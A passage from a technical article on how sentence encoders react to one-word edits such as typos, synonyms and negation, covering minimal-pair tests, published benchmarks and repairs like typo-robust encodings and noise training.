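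Brothers's method scores each vector by its match with a query vector and converts the scores into weights, as attention does. If a text has $N$ vectors with one signal vector among them, and the signal's score exceeds every other score by at least $M$, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (N-1)e^{-M}} .$$

For ten words and $M = 3$ this is 69%, as in the earlier attention example. A larger margin brings the pooled vector closer to the best one.

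The hotel sentence shows both the drawback and the benefit. Suppose again that word vectors have length 1 and cosines of 0.3 with each other, except that "helpful" and "rude" have a cosine of 0.7. "Helpful" is the only signal word, and all the other scores are equal.

| Edit | Cosine, plain mean | Cosine, adaptive pooling |
|---|---|---|
| "helpful" to "rude", same weight | 0.992 | 0.78 |
| "helpful" to an unrelated vector, same weight | 0.981 | 0.48 |
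| "helpful" to an unrelated vector that loses its extra weight | 0.981 | 0.66 |
| "today" to an unrelated vector | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Adaptive pooling makes the reversal of meaning much easier to detect and gives almost no weight to the change to "today". But if the encoder gives "hlepful" an unrelated vector, the misspelling still moves the sentence vector further than "rude" does, whether or not pooling gives it extra weight. Reducing dilution makes the quality of the word vectors matter more.

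A sentence encoder also has no obvious query. Brothers recommends using one of the signal vectors as the query, such as the vector of the agent that a program controls in a game, but in a sentence the important word depends on what the reader wants to know. In his tests on synthetic data, reinforcement learning, relational reasoning and images, the method beat the standard pooling rules. Ennadir and colleagues tried attention pooling on text and found it less dependable. It was the best rule for classifying tweets with GPT-2, at 70.8% against 68.6% for the mean. On a set of banking questions with Llama3-8B, it averaged 51.1%, with a standard deviation of 34 points between runs, while the mean scored 87.6%.

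Dilution can also be useful. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, built paragraphs with a known number of sentences on a given topic, and found that a score based on mean pooling tracked that number. Their most accurate classifiers for recognizing a topic in a single sentence used the last token for environmental topics and the maximum for social topics.

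## Testing an encoder with sentence pairs that differ in one word

Attention and training make it hard to calculate how far an edit will move a sentence vector, but anyone who can run the encoder can measure it. The usual method is to encode a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one word, and compute the cosine similarity of their vectors. The cosine alone does not show whether the movement is large for that encoder or whether the change in meaning justifies it, so the pairs need to be designed to test both.

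### Building and scoring the pairs

1. Take sentences from the kind of text the encoder will handle. In each one, choose a word that matters to the meaning and has both a synonym and an antonym.
2. Write one variant for each type of edit: a synonym, an antonym, a negation, an unrelated word that fits the grammar, and a typo.
3. Keep the number of words the same. Negation usually adds a word, but in the hotel sentence "not" can take the place of "very". Replacing "very" with "really" is then a harmless edit in the same position.
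4. Run the encoder's own tokenizer on every variant and record the change in token count. If "hlepful" becomes three tokens, part of the movement comes from the extra tokens, so typos that split a word belong in a separate group from those that don't.
5. Measure the encoder's cosines for two reference groups: random pairs of unrelated sentences, and true paraphrases that share few words.
6. For each sentence, check whether the edit that keeps the meaning gets a higher cosine than the edit that changes it. Report the share of sentences that pass, separately for each pair of edit types.

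A hundred sentences give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If 80% of them pass, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. With a thousand sentences, it is about two and a half.

### Why a cosine of 0.95 has no fixed meaning

One encoder may give unrelated sentences an average cosine of 0.1 and another 0.8. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, correct for this by rescaling. If $u$ is the encoder's average cosine for unrelated sentences, the normalized similarity is

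$$\frac{\cos - u}{1 - u},$$

which is 0 for a typical unrelated pair and 1 for identical vectors.

The scores below are invented. Encoder A has $u = 0.8$ and encoder B has $u = 0.1$. Each variant is compared with the original hotel sentence.

| Variant | A, cosine | A, normalized | B, cosine | B, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very" to "really" | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| "very" to "not" | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
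| "helpful" to "kind" | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| "helpful" to "rude" | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| "helpful" to "busy" | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| "helpful" to "hlepful" | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| True paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

At a cosine of 0.95, an edit has moved the vector a quarter of the way to an unrelated sentence in encoder A, but only about 6% of the way in encoder B. A program that treats pairs at 0.95 or above as duplicates would accept all six edits with encoder A, including "rude" and "not". With encoder B, it would accept only "really" and miss the true paraphrase.

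Ranking each encoder's scores avoids the problem because rescaling them doesn't change their order. Encoder A correctly ranks "kind" above "rude", but wrongly ranks "not" above "really" and "rude" above "hlepful". Encoder B gets all three comparisons right, but its order still isn't ideal because the typo moves the vector further than "kind" does.

A ranking doesn't include the size of the gap, so that is worth reporting too. Encoder A separates "kind" from "rude" by only 5% of its range, and a slightly different sentence could reverse their order. The paraphrase row matters most for search. With encoder A, a search for the original sentence would return the "rude" version before a review that makes the same point in other words.

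### Six edits and sixty encoders

Chiang and colleagues built their test set, HEROS, from 1,000 Reddit comments of roughly 8 to 25 words. In each comment, they picked a verb or adjective whose replacement would change the meaning of the sentence. They chose synonyms and antonyms by hand, using four online dictionaries. To get "random" words, they had BERT fill in a blank, then removed any words that were too close in meaning. They took typos from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings where possible, and otherwise made them by changing one or two letters at random. They also made two negated variants, one negating the main verb and the other the chosen word.

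They ran 60 encoders on the resulting 6,000 pairs. The table shows average normalized similarities for eight of the encoders. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

| Encoder | Synonym | Antonym | Negated main verb | Random word | Typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.988 | 0.833 | 0.842 |
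| SimCSE (BERT), no labelled pairs | 0.906 | 0.828 | 0.915 | 0.832 | 0.801 |
| SimCSE (BERT), trained on NLI pairs | 0.940 | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.839 | 0.874 |
| MPNet, questions and answers | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.947 | 0.838 | 0.879 |
| MPNet, paraphrases and NLI | 0.934 | 0.727 | 0.707 | 0.809 | 0.848 |
| MPNet, 32 datasets | 0.923 | 0.831 | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.850 |
| Sentence-T5, base size | 0.936 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.808 | 0.910 |
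| Sentence-T5, largest size | 0.939 | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.766 | 0.954 |

In the full results, all 60 encoders move the sentence vector less for a synonym than for an antonym, on average. They do worse on other comparisons. In 28 encoders, negating the main verb moves the vector less than a synonym does. A typo moves it further than a synonym in every encoder except the largest Sentence-T5, and further than an antonym in 24.

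The training data explain much of the difference between encoders. NLI datasets contain many contradictory pairs, and contrastive training pushes the vectors of such pairs apart. Training SimCSE on NLI data lowered its similarity for negated sentences from 0.915 to 0.778. Training on question-answer pairs has the opposite effect, because "the pool is open" and "the pool is not open" both answer the same question. Only 0.24% of the 1.17 billion pairs in the 32-dataset collection come from NLI data.

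GloVe's results are close to what the arithmetic for averages suggests, except that replacing a word had a larger effect than predicted. Adding "not" accounted for about 1% of the range, while antonyms and random words each accounted for 17%. The formula for static vectors predicts about 7% for an unrelated word in a fourteen-word sentence. It assumes that unrelated sentences share no words, but real ones share words such as "the" and "you". This narrows the range, so each content word accounts for more of it.

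Larger Sentence-T5 models handled typos better. Similarity after a typo rose from 0.910 in the smallest model to 0.954 in the largest, while similarity after a synonym substitution barely changed. Chiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger models' greater depth, but those models also have many more parameters (4.8 billion in the largest, against 110 million in the smallest).

Standard benchmark scores do not show how differently encoders respond to single-word edits. Two encoders had average scores of 81.07 and 81.12 on collections of human-rated sentence pairs. When the main verb of a sentence was negated, the similarity between the original and edited sentences was 0.884 for the first encoder and 0.734 for the second. The rated collections contain few pairs that differ in a single word.

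The scores need careful interpretation because the negated sentences gain or lose a word while the others keep their length. This makes encoders that average static vectors look better, but it does more harm to the comparison between negation and synonyms. The "random" words are also not fully unrelated because BERT picks words that suit the context. For example, "boosted my self-esteem" became "affects my self-esteem". All 60 encoders date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores show how training shapes sensitivity but are not a guide to which encoder to use now.

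### Typos and synonyms in classified texts

A second test from the same year measured classification accuracy instead of similarity. In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on top of two encoders and then altered the test texts. They simulated typos by replacing characters with their neighbours on the keyboard. In a separate edit, they replaced 20% of the words with synonyms, choosing adjectives and adverbs. The table gives the accuracy with the MPNet encoder.

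| Texts | Average words | Clean | Keyboard typos | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (TREC) | 10 | 96.6% | 80.0% | 95.4% |
| Tweets labelled by emotion | 19 | 93.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 235 | 93.8% | 91.1% | 93.2% |
| BBC news articles | 421 | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.6% |

Chavan and colleagues summarize the losses as up to 15 percent, although typos in tweets lowered scores by about 18 points with both encoders. The amount of noise is unclear because they give the rate as 5% of characters in their text but 5% of words in their description of the algorithm. Changing 5% of characters would damage about 23% of five-letter words, more than four times as many as changing 5% of words.

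The typos hardly affected the results for long texts, probably because these texts repeat information about their topic. A news article about football, for example, contains dozens of words related to sport, and most of them remain intact. Dilution of a single edit cannot be the reason, because longer texts contained more typos.

The researchers put the damage from typos down to unknown-word tokens. Both encoders use subword tokenizers, so misleading word pieces are the likelier cause.

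The same experiments show a limit of any test based on cosine similarity. Chavan and colleagues shuffled the words of each text and trained a small neural network to tell shuffled texts from ordinary ones by their sentence vectors. The network was right about 90% of the time on the questions and over 99% on the news articles, even though shuffled and ordinary news articles had an average cosine of about 0.97. A vector may therefore still contain information about an edit when the cosine is high, but a program relying on cosine will probably miss it.

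### True paraphrases against altered sentences

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, made the ranking test harder by using full paraphrases as the meaning-preserving variant. Each item has an original sentence $s$, a paraphrase $p$ and a "foil" $f$, which keeps most of the wording but changes the meaning. An encoder passes if

$$\cos(s, p) > \cos(s, f).$$

To make a foil, a program converted the sentence into a graph that records who does what to whom, changed one element of the graph, and turned the result back into text. It could add a negation, substitute an antonym, swap two roles (changing "the snake bites the tiger" to "the tiger bites the snake"), delete an element, or substitute a hypernym (a more general word, such as "animal" for "snake"). The researchers kept only the foils that a separate NLI model labelled a contradiction with more than 90% confidence.

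One study tested 29 encoders on two sets of paraphrases. In the first set, from a collection called PAWS, the paraphrases share most of their words with the originals (an average overlap of 0.90). In the second, which ChatGPT wrote, the overlap is 0.40. The encoders passed 92% of the first set on average, but 58% of the second. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, fell from 97% to 55%. The best model overall, sentence-t5-large, scored 96% and 82%.

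An encoder can look excellent or mediocre depending on which meaning-preserving edit the tester compares with the meaning-changing one. Replacing one word with a synonym makes the test easier than paraphrasing freely, because the sentence with the synonym and the sentence with the changed meaning both share almost all their words with the original.

Li and colleagues also report how much each of the five kinds of foil contributed to the errors. The figure is 30.96% for antonyms, 29.17% for negations and 8.69% for hypernyms. These are best read as shares of all errors rather than error rates, because the five figures add up to 100% and the average encoder failed 42% of the items with ChatGPT paraphrases. The shares depend on how many foils of each kind the test contains. Dividing a kind's share of the errors by its share of the test items, and multiplying by 42%, gives a rough error rate for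 that kind.

| Change | Share of test items | Share of errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 36.5% | 29.2% | 33% |
| Antonym | 30.4% | 31.0% | 42% |
| Hypernym | 8.2% | 8.7% | 44% |
| Deleted element | 9.6% | 10.3% | 45% |
| Swapped roles | 15.3% | 20.8% | 57% |

The estimates assume that the errors follow the make-up of the ChatGPT set, which supplies 87% of the items. Under this assumption, negation was the easiest change to detect and swapped roles were the hardest. An average of static vectors cannot detect a pure role swap, because the words stay the same.

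The foils are not strict minimal pairs, because converting a sentence to a graph and back can alter other words. In one foil, the British politician David Willetts became "David Blankts". Deleting an element also normally makes a sentence vaguer rather than contradictory, so the strict filter favours deletions that remove a "not". The result for "deleted element" therefore partly reflects how encoders respond to negation.

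A high rank on MTEB, a general leaderboard, did not guarantee a good result on this test. The rank correlation between the two was 0.54. Of the 29 encoders, cde-small-v1 came first on MTEB and nineteenth on this test. Li and colleagues chose their models partly for efficiency, and most are small. Developers now also build embedding models from much larger language models, and these embedding models need to be tested separately.

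### Inserting "not" and inserting "the"

Concept Separation Curves, the method behind the comparison of "not" with an added article by Keuren and colleagues, need no paraphrases or antonyms, and both edits add one word. For each sentence the program makes up to three versions of each kind, with the new word in random places. It then draws one smoothed curve of the cosines for the articles and another for the negations, scales both to the same area, and measures how much they overlap:

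$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \min(a_i, b_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the heights of the two curves at cosine $i$. An overlap of 0 means complete separation, and 1 means that the curves coincide.

| Encoder | Dutch job skills | Dutch web text, short | Dutch web text, all | English web text, short | English web text, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP (Dutch BERT) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
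| LaBSE (multilingual) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| TF-IDF | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| fastText (Dutch) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| MPNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

GroNLP's clean separation on the Dutch job skills does not hold in English. With most encoders, the overlap is greater when longer sentences are included, as expected if greater length reduces the effect of both edits.

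The TF-IDF row shows that this test can separate the two groups without any information about meaning. On the job skills, TF-IDF separates them better than fastText does. It can do so because "niet" ("not") and the Dutch articles occur in different numbers of documents and so have different weights. A fair control word should be about as common as the negation it is compared with.

The overlap also ignores direction, so an encoder that always placed the negated sentence closer to the original than the harmless one would score 0, the same as a perfect encoder. Keuren and colleagues acknowledge this and also show the curves.

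Pooling all sentences into two curves can also make them overlap when the encoder ranks the edits correctly within each sentence. Suppose a short sentence has a cosine of 0.95 after an added article and 0.90 after an added "not", and a long sentence has 0.99 and 0.96. The encoder scores the article above "not" in both sentences, but the curves overlap because the long sentence with "not" scores higher than the short one with an article. Ranking the edits within each sentence avoids this problem. Part of the rise in overlap on the unfiltered web text may come from mixing short and long sentences.

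Many of MPNet's cosines were close to −1 after one word was inserted, which Keuren and colleagues attribute to a strong reaction to token position. This result is hard to accept as it stands, because the MPNet encoders in HEROS did not show it. It may come from how the researchers set up the model.

Comparing edits that add different numbers of words can be misleading. In the SONAR example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, a long sentence with "not" added had a cosine of 0.98 with the original, which is good evidence that the encoder barely reacts to that negation. Adding "very well" lowered the cosine by 0.04, compared with 0.02 for "not", but this comparison is weaker evidence because "very well" is two words. In a plain average of static vectors, two added words lower the cosine by about twice as much as one. SONAR is not a plain average, but the number of words could still explain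 why "very well" had the larger effect. Inserting one harmless word, such as "also", would have been a better control.

### Measuring each word's contribution

A tester who does not know which words an encoder relies on can find out before writing the pairs. Yao, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *How do Words Contribute to Sentence Semantics?*, hide one word at a time behind a mask token and measure how far the sentence vector moves. If $d_i$ is one minus the cosine between the original and the sentence with word $i$ masked, the word's share is

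$$v_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}.$$

When a word consists of several tokens, its movement is the sum of the movements from masking each token in turn. If the encoder averaged static vectors with equal lengths and equal cosines, every word in the hotel sentence would have a share of 10%. A larger share for "helpful" than for "the" shows that the encoder does not dilute every word equally.

To judge whether the shares are sensible, Yao and colleagues used sentences that people had shortened, along with news sentences and their headlines. The words that survive the shortening count as important. If a sentence has $n$ words of which $k$ are important, and the important words have an average share of $\bar v$, the score is

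$$\frac{\bar v - 1/n}{1/k - 1/n}.$$

The score is 0 if the important words get no more than an equal share, and 1 if they get everything. In the hotel sentence, suppose that "staff", "hotel" and "helpful" are the important words and together have 60% of the total. Their average share is 20%, and the score is 0.10 divided by 0.233, or 0.43.

Mean-pooled GloVe vectors scored 15.9% on average across three datasets, and the vector at BERT's special first token scored 1.0%. SimCSE scored 13.0% when trained without labelled pairs and 17.0% when trained with NLI pairs. An MPNet encoder trained on 32 datasets scored highest, at 48.0%. Three people judged 100 pairs of these word distributions, and the score agreed with their preference in 87.

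In HEROS, MPNet encoders trained on the 32 datasets gave negated sentences a similarity of about 0.9 to the originals. The NLI-trained SimCSE gave them 0.78, although it puts far less weight on important words. An encoder can therefore concentrate on important words and still respond weakly to "not". Shortened sentences and headlines mostly keep topic words, so the score for weighting important words favours encoders that attend to the topic.

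Training data can also give some words too much weight. Yao and colleagues found that an encoder trained on NLI data was sometimes unusually sensitive to numbers and dates, probably because the people who wrote the contradictory sentences often just changed a number. In the hotel reviews, that sensitivity could help the encoder distinguish "two nights" from "nine nights".

A sentence with a mask token is unlike ordinary text, so some of the movement may come from the mask rather than the missing word. The shares are best used to choose where to edit. They do not predict the effect of a particular replacement, since a position's share is the same whether the new word is "kind" or "rude".

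### Mistakes that spoil the test

The most common mistake is to treat a substitution as harmless when it changes the meaning. SenTest probably contains many such cases. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the MPNet encoder's score by about 15 points on tweets, but hardly at all on the other texts. Chavan and colleagues don't settle on a reason, but they note that their tool often chose replacements from a word's neighbours in a table of word vectors, ignoring context. Such tables place opposites close together, and the adjectives and adverbs that the tool replaced often carry the emotion of a tweet. If the tool replaced "happy" with "sad" and the classifier correctly changed its label, the test counted the change as an error.

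Typos and negations need a similar check. Swapping two letters can turn "form" into "from", which is also a real word. One HEROS sentence contains "that is why it is (or was) illegal", and its negation begins "that is not why". The negation applies only to the reason, so the thing is still illegal.

Averages can hide the most important failures. If a typo leaves 90% of sentences at a similarity of 0.98 and the other 10% at 0.68, the average is still 0.95. The share of failed rankings and the lowest 5% of scores make such failures easier to see. Testing one random typo per word also reveals little about the effect of the worst typo, so a test for a spam filter needs deliberately chosen misspellings as well. For classifiers, the measure $\rho$ is more thorough because it involves trying every word in the vocabulary.

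Similarity filters cause a subtler error. Researchers who generate edits automatically often use a sentence encoder to discard those that change the meaning, as Xu and colleagues did with a cosine threshold of 0.8. Chiang and colleagues object that such a threshold is meaningless unless one knows how the filter responds to sentences with nearly the same words. An undersensitive filter keeps edits such as "not" and "rude" as if they were harmless, and the encoder under test is then penalized for responding to them. An oversensitive filter discards the typos that change its own vectors most, so if the encoder under test resembles the filter, the test loses the typos that would have exposed that encoder's weakness.

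*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* reports a test of how well a cosine filter detects changes in meaning. A language model rewrote the second sentence of many two-sentence passages from US federal regulations, either keeping the meaning or contradicting or distorting it. A program then compared each passage with its closest match in the original text by cosine distance. Even with the half of the cases that were hardest to classify set aside, the program missed a quarter of the passages whose meaning had changed, though it wrongly flagged only six of more than 10,000 faithful ones.

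An NLI model is a better filter than cosine similarity because its training includes contradictions, but it still determines which edits remain in the test. When Li and colleagues changed the setting to keep foils the NLI model judged neutral, the encoders' ranking stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.91. They also had two people read 200 of the original foils, and each found a changed meaning in at least 98% of them. Reading a sample of that size takes a few hours and catches errors that an automatic filter may miss.

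## Repairs and what each one costs

The edits that an encoder mishandles in a minimal-pair test point to the stage that needs repair. If typos that split a word do far more damage than typos that leave the token count unchanged, the problem starts with the tokens. If the encoder ranks "rude" above "kind", the problem is in its training or in how a program compares the vectors, so better spelling won't help. If the ranking is right but every gap shrinks in long texts, a weighted pooling rule may help.

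After any repair, the meaning-changing edits are worth rerunning along with the harmless ones. Suppose a repair raises the cosine between the hotel sentence and its "hlepful" version from 0.87 to 0.97. If the cosine for "rude" has also risen, from 0.64 to 0.95, the encoder has become less sensitive to edits in general rather than better at handling typos.

### Giving a word and its typos the same code

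*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) applies a fixed rule to the text before it reaches the model, so that a word and its likely typos become the same input. The paper assumes an attacker who may make one edit in every word by adding, dropping or replacing a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, but who may not change the first or last letter. Even "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 permitted versions.

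1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English.
2. Link two words if one edit to each can produce the same string. "Not" and "next" are linked because both can turn into "net".
3. Group linked words into clusters, and replace every word with the most frequent member of its cluster.
4. Replace a misspelling that is not in the vocabulary with the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. "Hlepful" gets the code of "helpful".
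5. Replace any other string with BERT's mask token.
6. Train BERT on text rewritten in this way.

Most texts have only a few possible code sequences, however many typos the attacker tries. In one of the two clusterings below, 66% of the film reviews have only one possible sequence. Jones and colleagues could therefore run the classifier on every sequence and get its exact accuracy under the worst permitted typos, whereas certified training gives only a lower limit on that accuracy.

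Connected components, the simpler clustering method, puts every chain of linked words into one cluster. This gives the most stable codes, but it also joins words that share no typo. For example, "at" and "about" end up in the same cluster because each shares a typo with the rare word "abet".

Agglomerative clustering starts with each word on its own and keeps merging the two clusters that most improve the score

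$$\Phi = \gamma\,\text{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab},$$

$$\text{Stab} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|, \qquad \text{Fid} = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_w \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$, and $B(w)$ is the set of codes that its typos can reach. Each word has its own axis, $v_w$ is the unit vector along it, and $\mu_w$ is the frequency-weighted mean of the cluster that contains $w$. Merging two single words with frequencies $p \ge q$ lowers fidelity by $2pq/(p+q)$, which lies between $q$ and $2q$, so the loss depends mainly on the frequency of the rarer word. Merging "at" and "about" would lower fidelity a lot and stabilize only the typos of "abet", so they stay in separate clusters.

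The table gives average accuracy on six GLUE classification tasks. The typo corrector is Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser, with unknown words replaced by "a".

| System | Clean text | Typos chosen to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos as well | 83.1% | at most 12.2% |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| Connected components, then BERT | 72.7% | 70.0% |
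| Agglomerative clusters, then BERT | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The first three figures in the last column come from a limited search for harmful typos, so the true values may be lower but not higher. The lead over the typo corrector is therefore at least 36 points. On film reviews, the agglomerative version scored 80.7% with typos allowed in every word, while the recogniser scored 75.0% against a single typo.

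The repair lowered accuracy on clean text by ten points. The loss was smallest for paraphrases of news sentences (3.9 points) and largest for MNLI (15.5), a natural language inference task in which a single word often determines the answer.

The lost accuracy comes from merged words. "Staff" and "stuff" differ by one letter, as do "rude" and "ride", so connected components give each pair a single code. "The next hotel" would probably become "the not hotel", because "not" is far more common than "next". Two sentences that differ only in such a pair become identical, and no later stage can separate them. Agglomerative clustering breaks up the long chains, but it doesn't solve this problem. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the value that Jones and colleagues used, merging two words that share a typo gains $0.7q$ in stability and loses less than $0.6q$ in fidelity, if no other words are involved.

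Guaranteeing robustness to fewer kinds of edits sacrifices less accuracy. Sperduti and Moreo's counts suggest that few real words share a code if the attacker may only rearrange inner letters. Codes built for that attack kept 81.4% accuracy on both clean and scrambled text, 4.8 points below BERT's score on clean text. Without the codes, BERT fell to 15.7% or less on scrambled text.

Jones and colleagues tested classifiers they had trained on the codes. A ready-made sentence encoder was never trained on text like "the not hotel", so it would need retraining too, and a search engine would have to re-encode all its documents.

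### Training the encoder on noisy text

Noise training leaves the text alone and changes the encoder. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, did this for LASER, a multilingual sentence encoder. They kept the original as a frozen teacher $T$ and trained a student $S$ to give the noisy version $\tilde{x}$ of a sentence the vector that the teacher gives the clean version $x$, by minimizing

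$$\lVert S(\tilde{x}) - T(x) \rVert^2 .$$

The training data were two million English sentences from the web. A program added keyboard typos, common misspellings, confusions such as "loose" for "lose", slang, abbreviations, digits in place of letters, and missing or extra spaces. It left some sentences unchanged, so the student also learned to encode clean text.

Because the student is trained to match the teacher's vectors, document vectors already computed with the teacher should remain usable. However, the student also learns the teacher's errors. For example, if the teacher places "rude staff" close to "helpful staff", the student learns to do the same.

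Nishimwe and colleagues report scores up to eleven times better than LASER's on artificial noise, but only up to twice as good on real posts from social media. The artificial test used the same kinds of noise as the training, which probably explains much of the difference. One of their measures, a useful check on any such repair, requires the encoder to match each noisy sentence to its clean version among decoys with a different number, a different name or a reversed cause. An encoder that had become insensitive to small changes in wording would pick the decoys.

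How well noise training carries over to new errors depends on which edits it includes. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* found added and dropped letters essential for coping with human misspellings. People also differ in the mistakes they make. *PersonalQuery-Benchmark (2026)*, a test for product search, builds a profile of each user's writing errors from their past texts and applies it to that user's queries. Noise training helps little against deliberately chosen typos (12.2% in the table above).

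### Typos in search queries

Search queries are short, so one typo can affect a large part of the input. In *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) added one typo to each of about 7,000 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries and 8.8 million passages. BERT's tokenizer split the queries into seven tokens on average, and the typo changed two or three of those tokens in 77% of cases.

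They combined two repairs. CharacterBERT replaces the word pieces with a convolutional network over letters, so a misspelled word still enters the transformer as one vector. Self-teaching changes the training:

1. Make a misspelled version $q'$ of each training query $q$.
2. Score both against the same candidate passages, and convert each set of scores into probabilities, $s_{q'}$ and $s_q$.
3. Minimize the ordinary search loss on the clean query plus the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

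$$L = L_{\text{search}}(q) + \sum_p s_{q'}(p) \log \frac{s_{q'}(p)}{s_q(p)} .$$

The second term adjusts only the misspelled query's scores, so the clean query's scores serve as a fixed target. Nishimwe and colleagues train their student model to reproduce a vector, while this method only requires the misspelled query to produce the same passage ranking as the clean query.

The table also includes BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and two spelling checkers. The MS MARCO score is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten, averaged over queries. The other two columns use 60 misspelled queries from an old AOL search log and their corrected versions. The score in those columns, nDCG, is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

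| Method | MS MARCO, clean | MS MARCO, typo | AOL, corrected | AOL, typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.095 | 0.527 | 0.212 |
| BERT | 0.325 | 0.136 | 0.722 | 0.283 |
| CharacterBERT | 0.327 | 0.159 | 0.716 | 0.297 |
| BERT, self-teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 | 0.725 | 0.433 |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 0.706 | 0.473 |
| Open-source checker, then BERT | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.700 | 0.475 |
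| Microsoft's checker, then BERT | 0.324 | 0.303 | 0.719 | 0.716 |

Character-level encoding helped much less than self-teaching, a training method. Typos lowered BERT's score on MS MARCO by 0.189. CharacterBERT alone recovered 0.023 of that loss, self-teaching alone recovered 0.092, and the two together recovered 0.127. The combination adds only about a millisecond per query.

Microsoft's commercial checker did better than either repair and removed almost all the damage on the AOL queries. It draws on large amounts of search data, so it may suit old search logs particularly well. Correcting everything can also do harm. The open-source checker changed words that were already right, which lowered the score on clean MS MARCO queries from 0.325 to 0.276.

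Whether a repair pays depends on how common typos are. If it costs $c$ on clean queries and gains $g$ on misspelled ones, it breaks even when the share of misspelled queries is

$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

For CharacterBERT with self-teaching on the AOL queries, $c$ is 0.016 and $g$ is 0.190, so the share is about 8%. Zhuang and Zuccon also found about 8% when they mixed the two kinds of query, and the advantage became statistically significant at about 30%. For Microsoft's checker, the share is below 1%.

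Many search engines now use encoders built from large language models, and some of these handle typos better than older encoders without any special repair. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) misspelled one word in each MS MARCO query. The nDCG score fell by about 42% for Contriever, an older BERT-style encoder, but by only 6% to 12% for three general-purpose encoders built from language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE). Two other encoders built from language models, specialized for queries that require reasoning, lost about 27%.

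Replacing a word with a synonym hurt the best of these encoders more, lowering the MS MARCO score by 22% to 27% across the models. Some of that loss may be legitimate, because the replacements ignored context and a bad synonym in a six-word query changes what the user is asking for. Li and colleagues also tried two repairs inside the encoder, training it to spread its vectors more evenly and letting attention run in both directions, but neither brought a consistent gain.

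Encoders still match names poorly, but adding a search by spelling can help. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research (2026)* matches names by taking the 30 nearest candidates from an encoder and 30 more from TF-IDF over character n-grams. The encoder can match "OKC" to "Oklahoma City", which have no n-grams in common, while the n-grams match "Montegomery" to "Montgomery". Removing the n-gram search lowered accuracy on every set of names. Taking all 60 candidates from the encoder restored average accuracy but still missed more short names than the combined search.

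Search errors also affect systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations (2026)*, a language model used Contriever to look up passages. In one set-up, spelling errors lowered the share of correct answers from 37.6% to 23.0% on one set of questions and from 27.6% to 17.6% on another. The language model also read the misspelled question, so the encoder may not be responsible for the whole drop.

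### Giving more weight to negation

None of these repairs helps an encoder that ignores "not". If an encoder's vectors contain the negation but cosine similarity hides it, a program can change how it compares the vectors without changing the encoder. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives each coordinate of the vector its own weight.

The method starts from sets of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase and a negated version. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate. For each coordinate $k$, Cao subtracts the term for the negated pair from the term for the paraphrase pair, then averages the difference over the training examples. After division by the largest average, the result is $\bar v^k$, which is high if the coordinate helps to tell a paraphrase from a negation. The weight is

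$$w^k = \frac{e^{a \bar v^k}}{\sum_i e^{a \bar v^i}},$$

where a larger $a$ favours the helpful coordinates more strongly and $a = 0$ weights them all equally. The program multiplies each vector by these weights before computing the cosine.

Suppose an encoder maps a sentence to (3, 3, 1), its paraphrase to (4, 1, 1) and its negation to (3, 3, −1), so that only the third coordinate reflects the "not". The negation then has a higher cosine with the original (0.89) than the paraphrase does (0.87). Doubling the third coordinate corrects the order, giving 0.64 for the negation and 0.88 for the paraphrase. But it also raises the cosine for a sentence about something else, at (3, −3, 1), from 0.05 to 0.18, because topic now counts for less.

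Cao tested whether encoders place a paraphrase closer to the original sentence than a negated version. A harder test combines negations with antonyms and has three candidates, so random guessing scores 33%. The correlation column compares cosine similarities with human ratings of ordinary sentence pairs. The arrows show the change after weighting. For the harder test, the weights come from 200 examples of the same kind.

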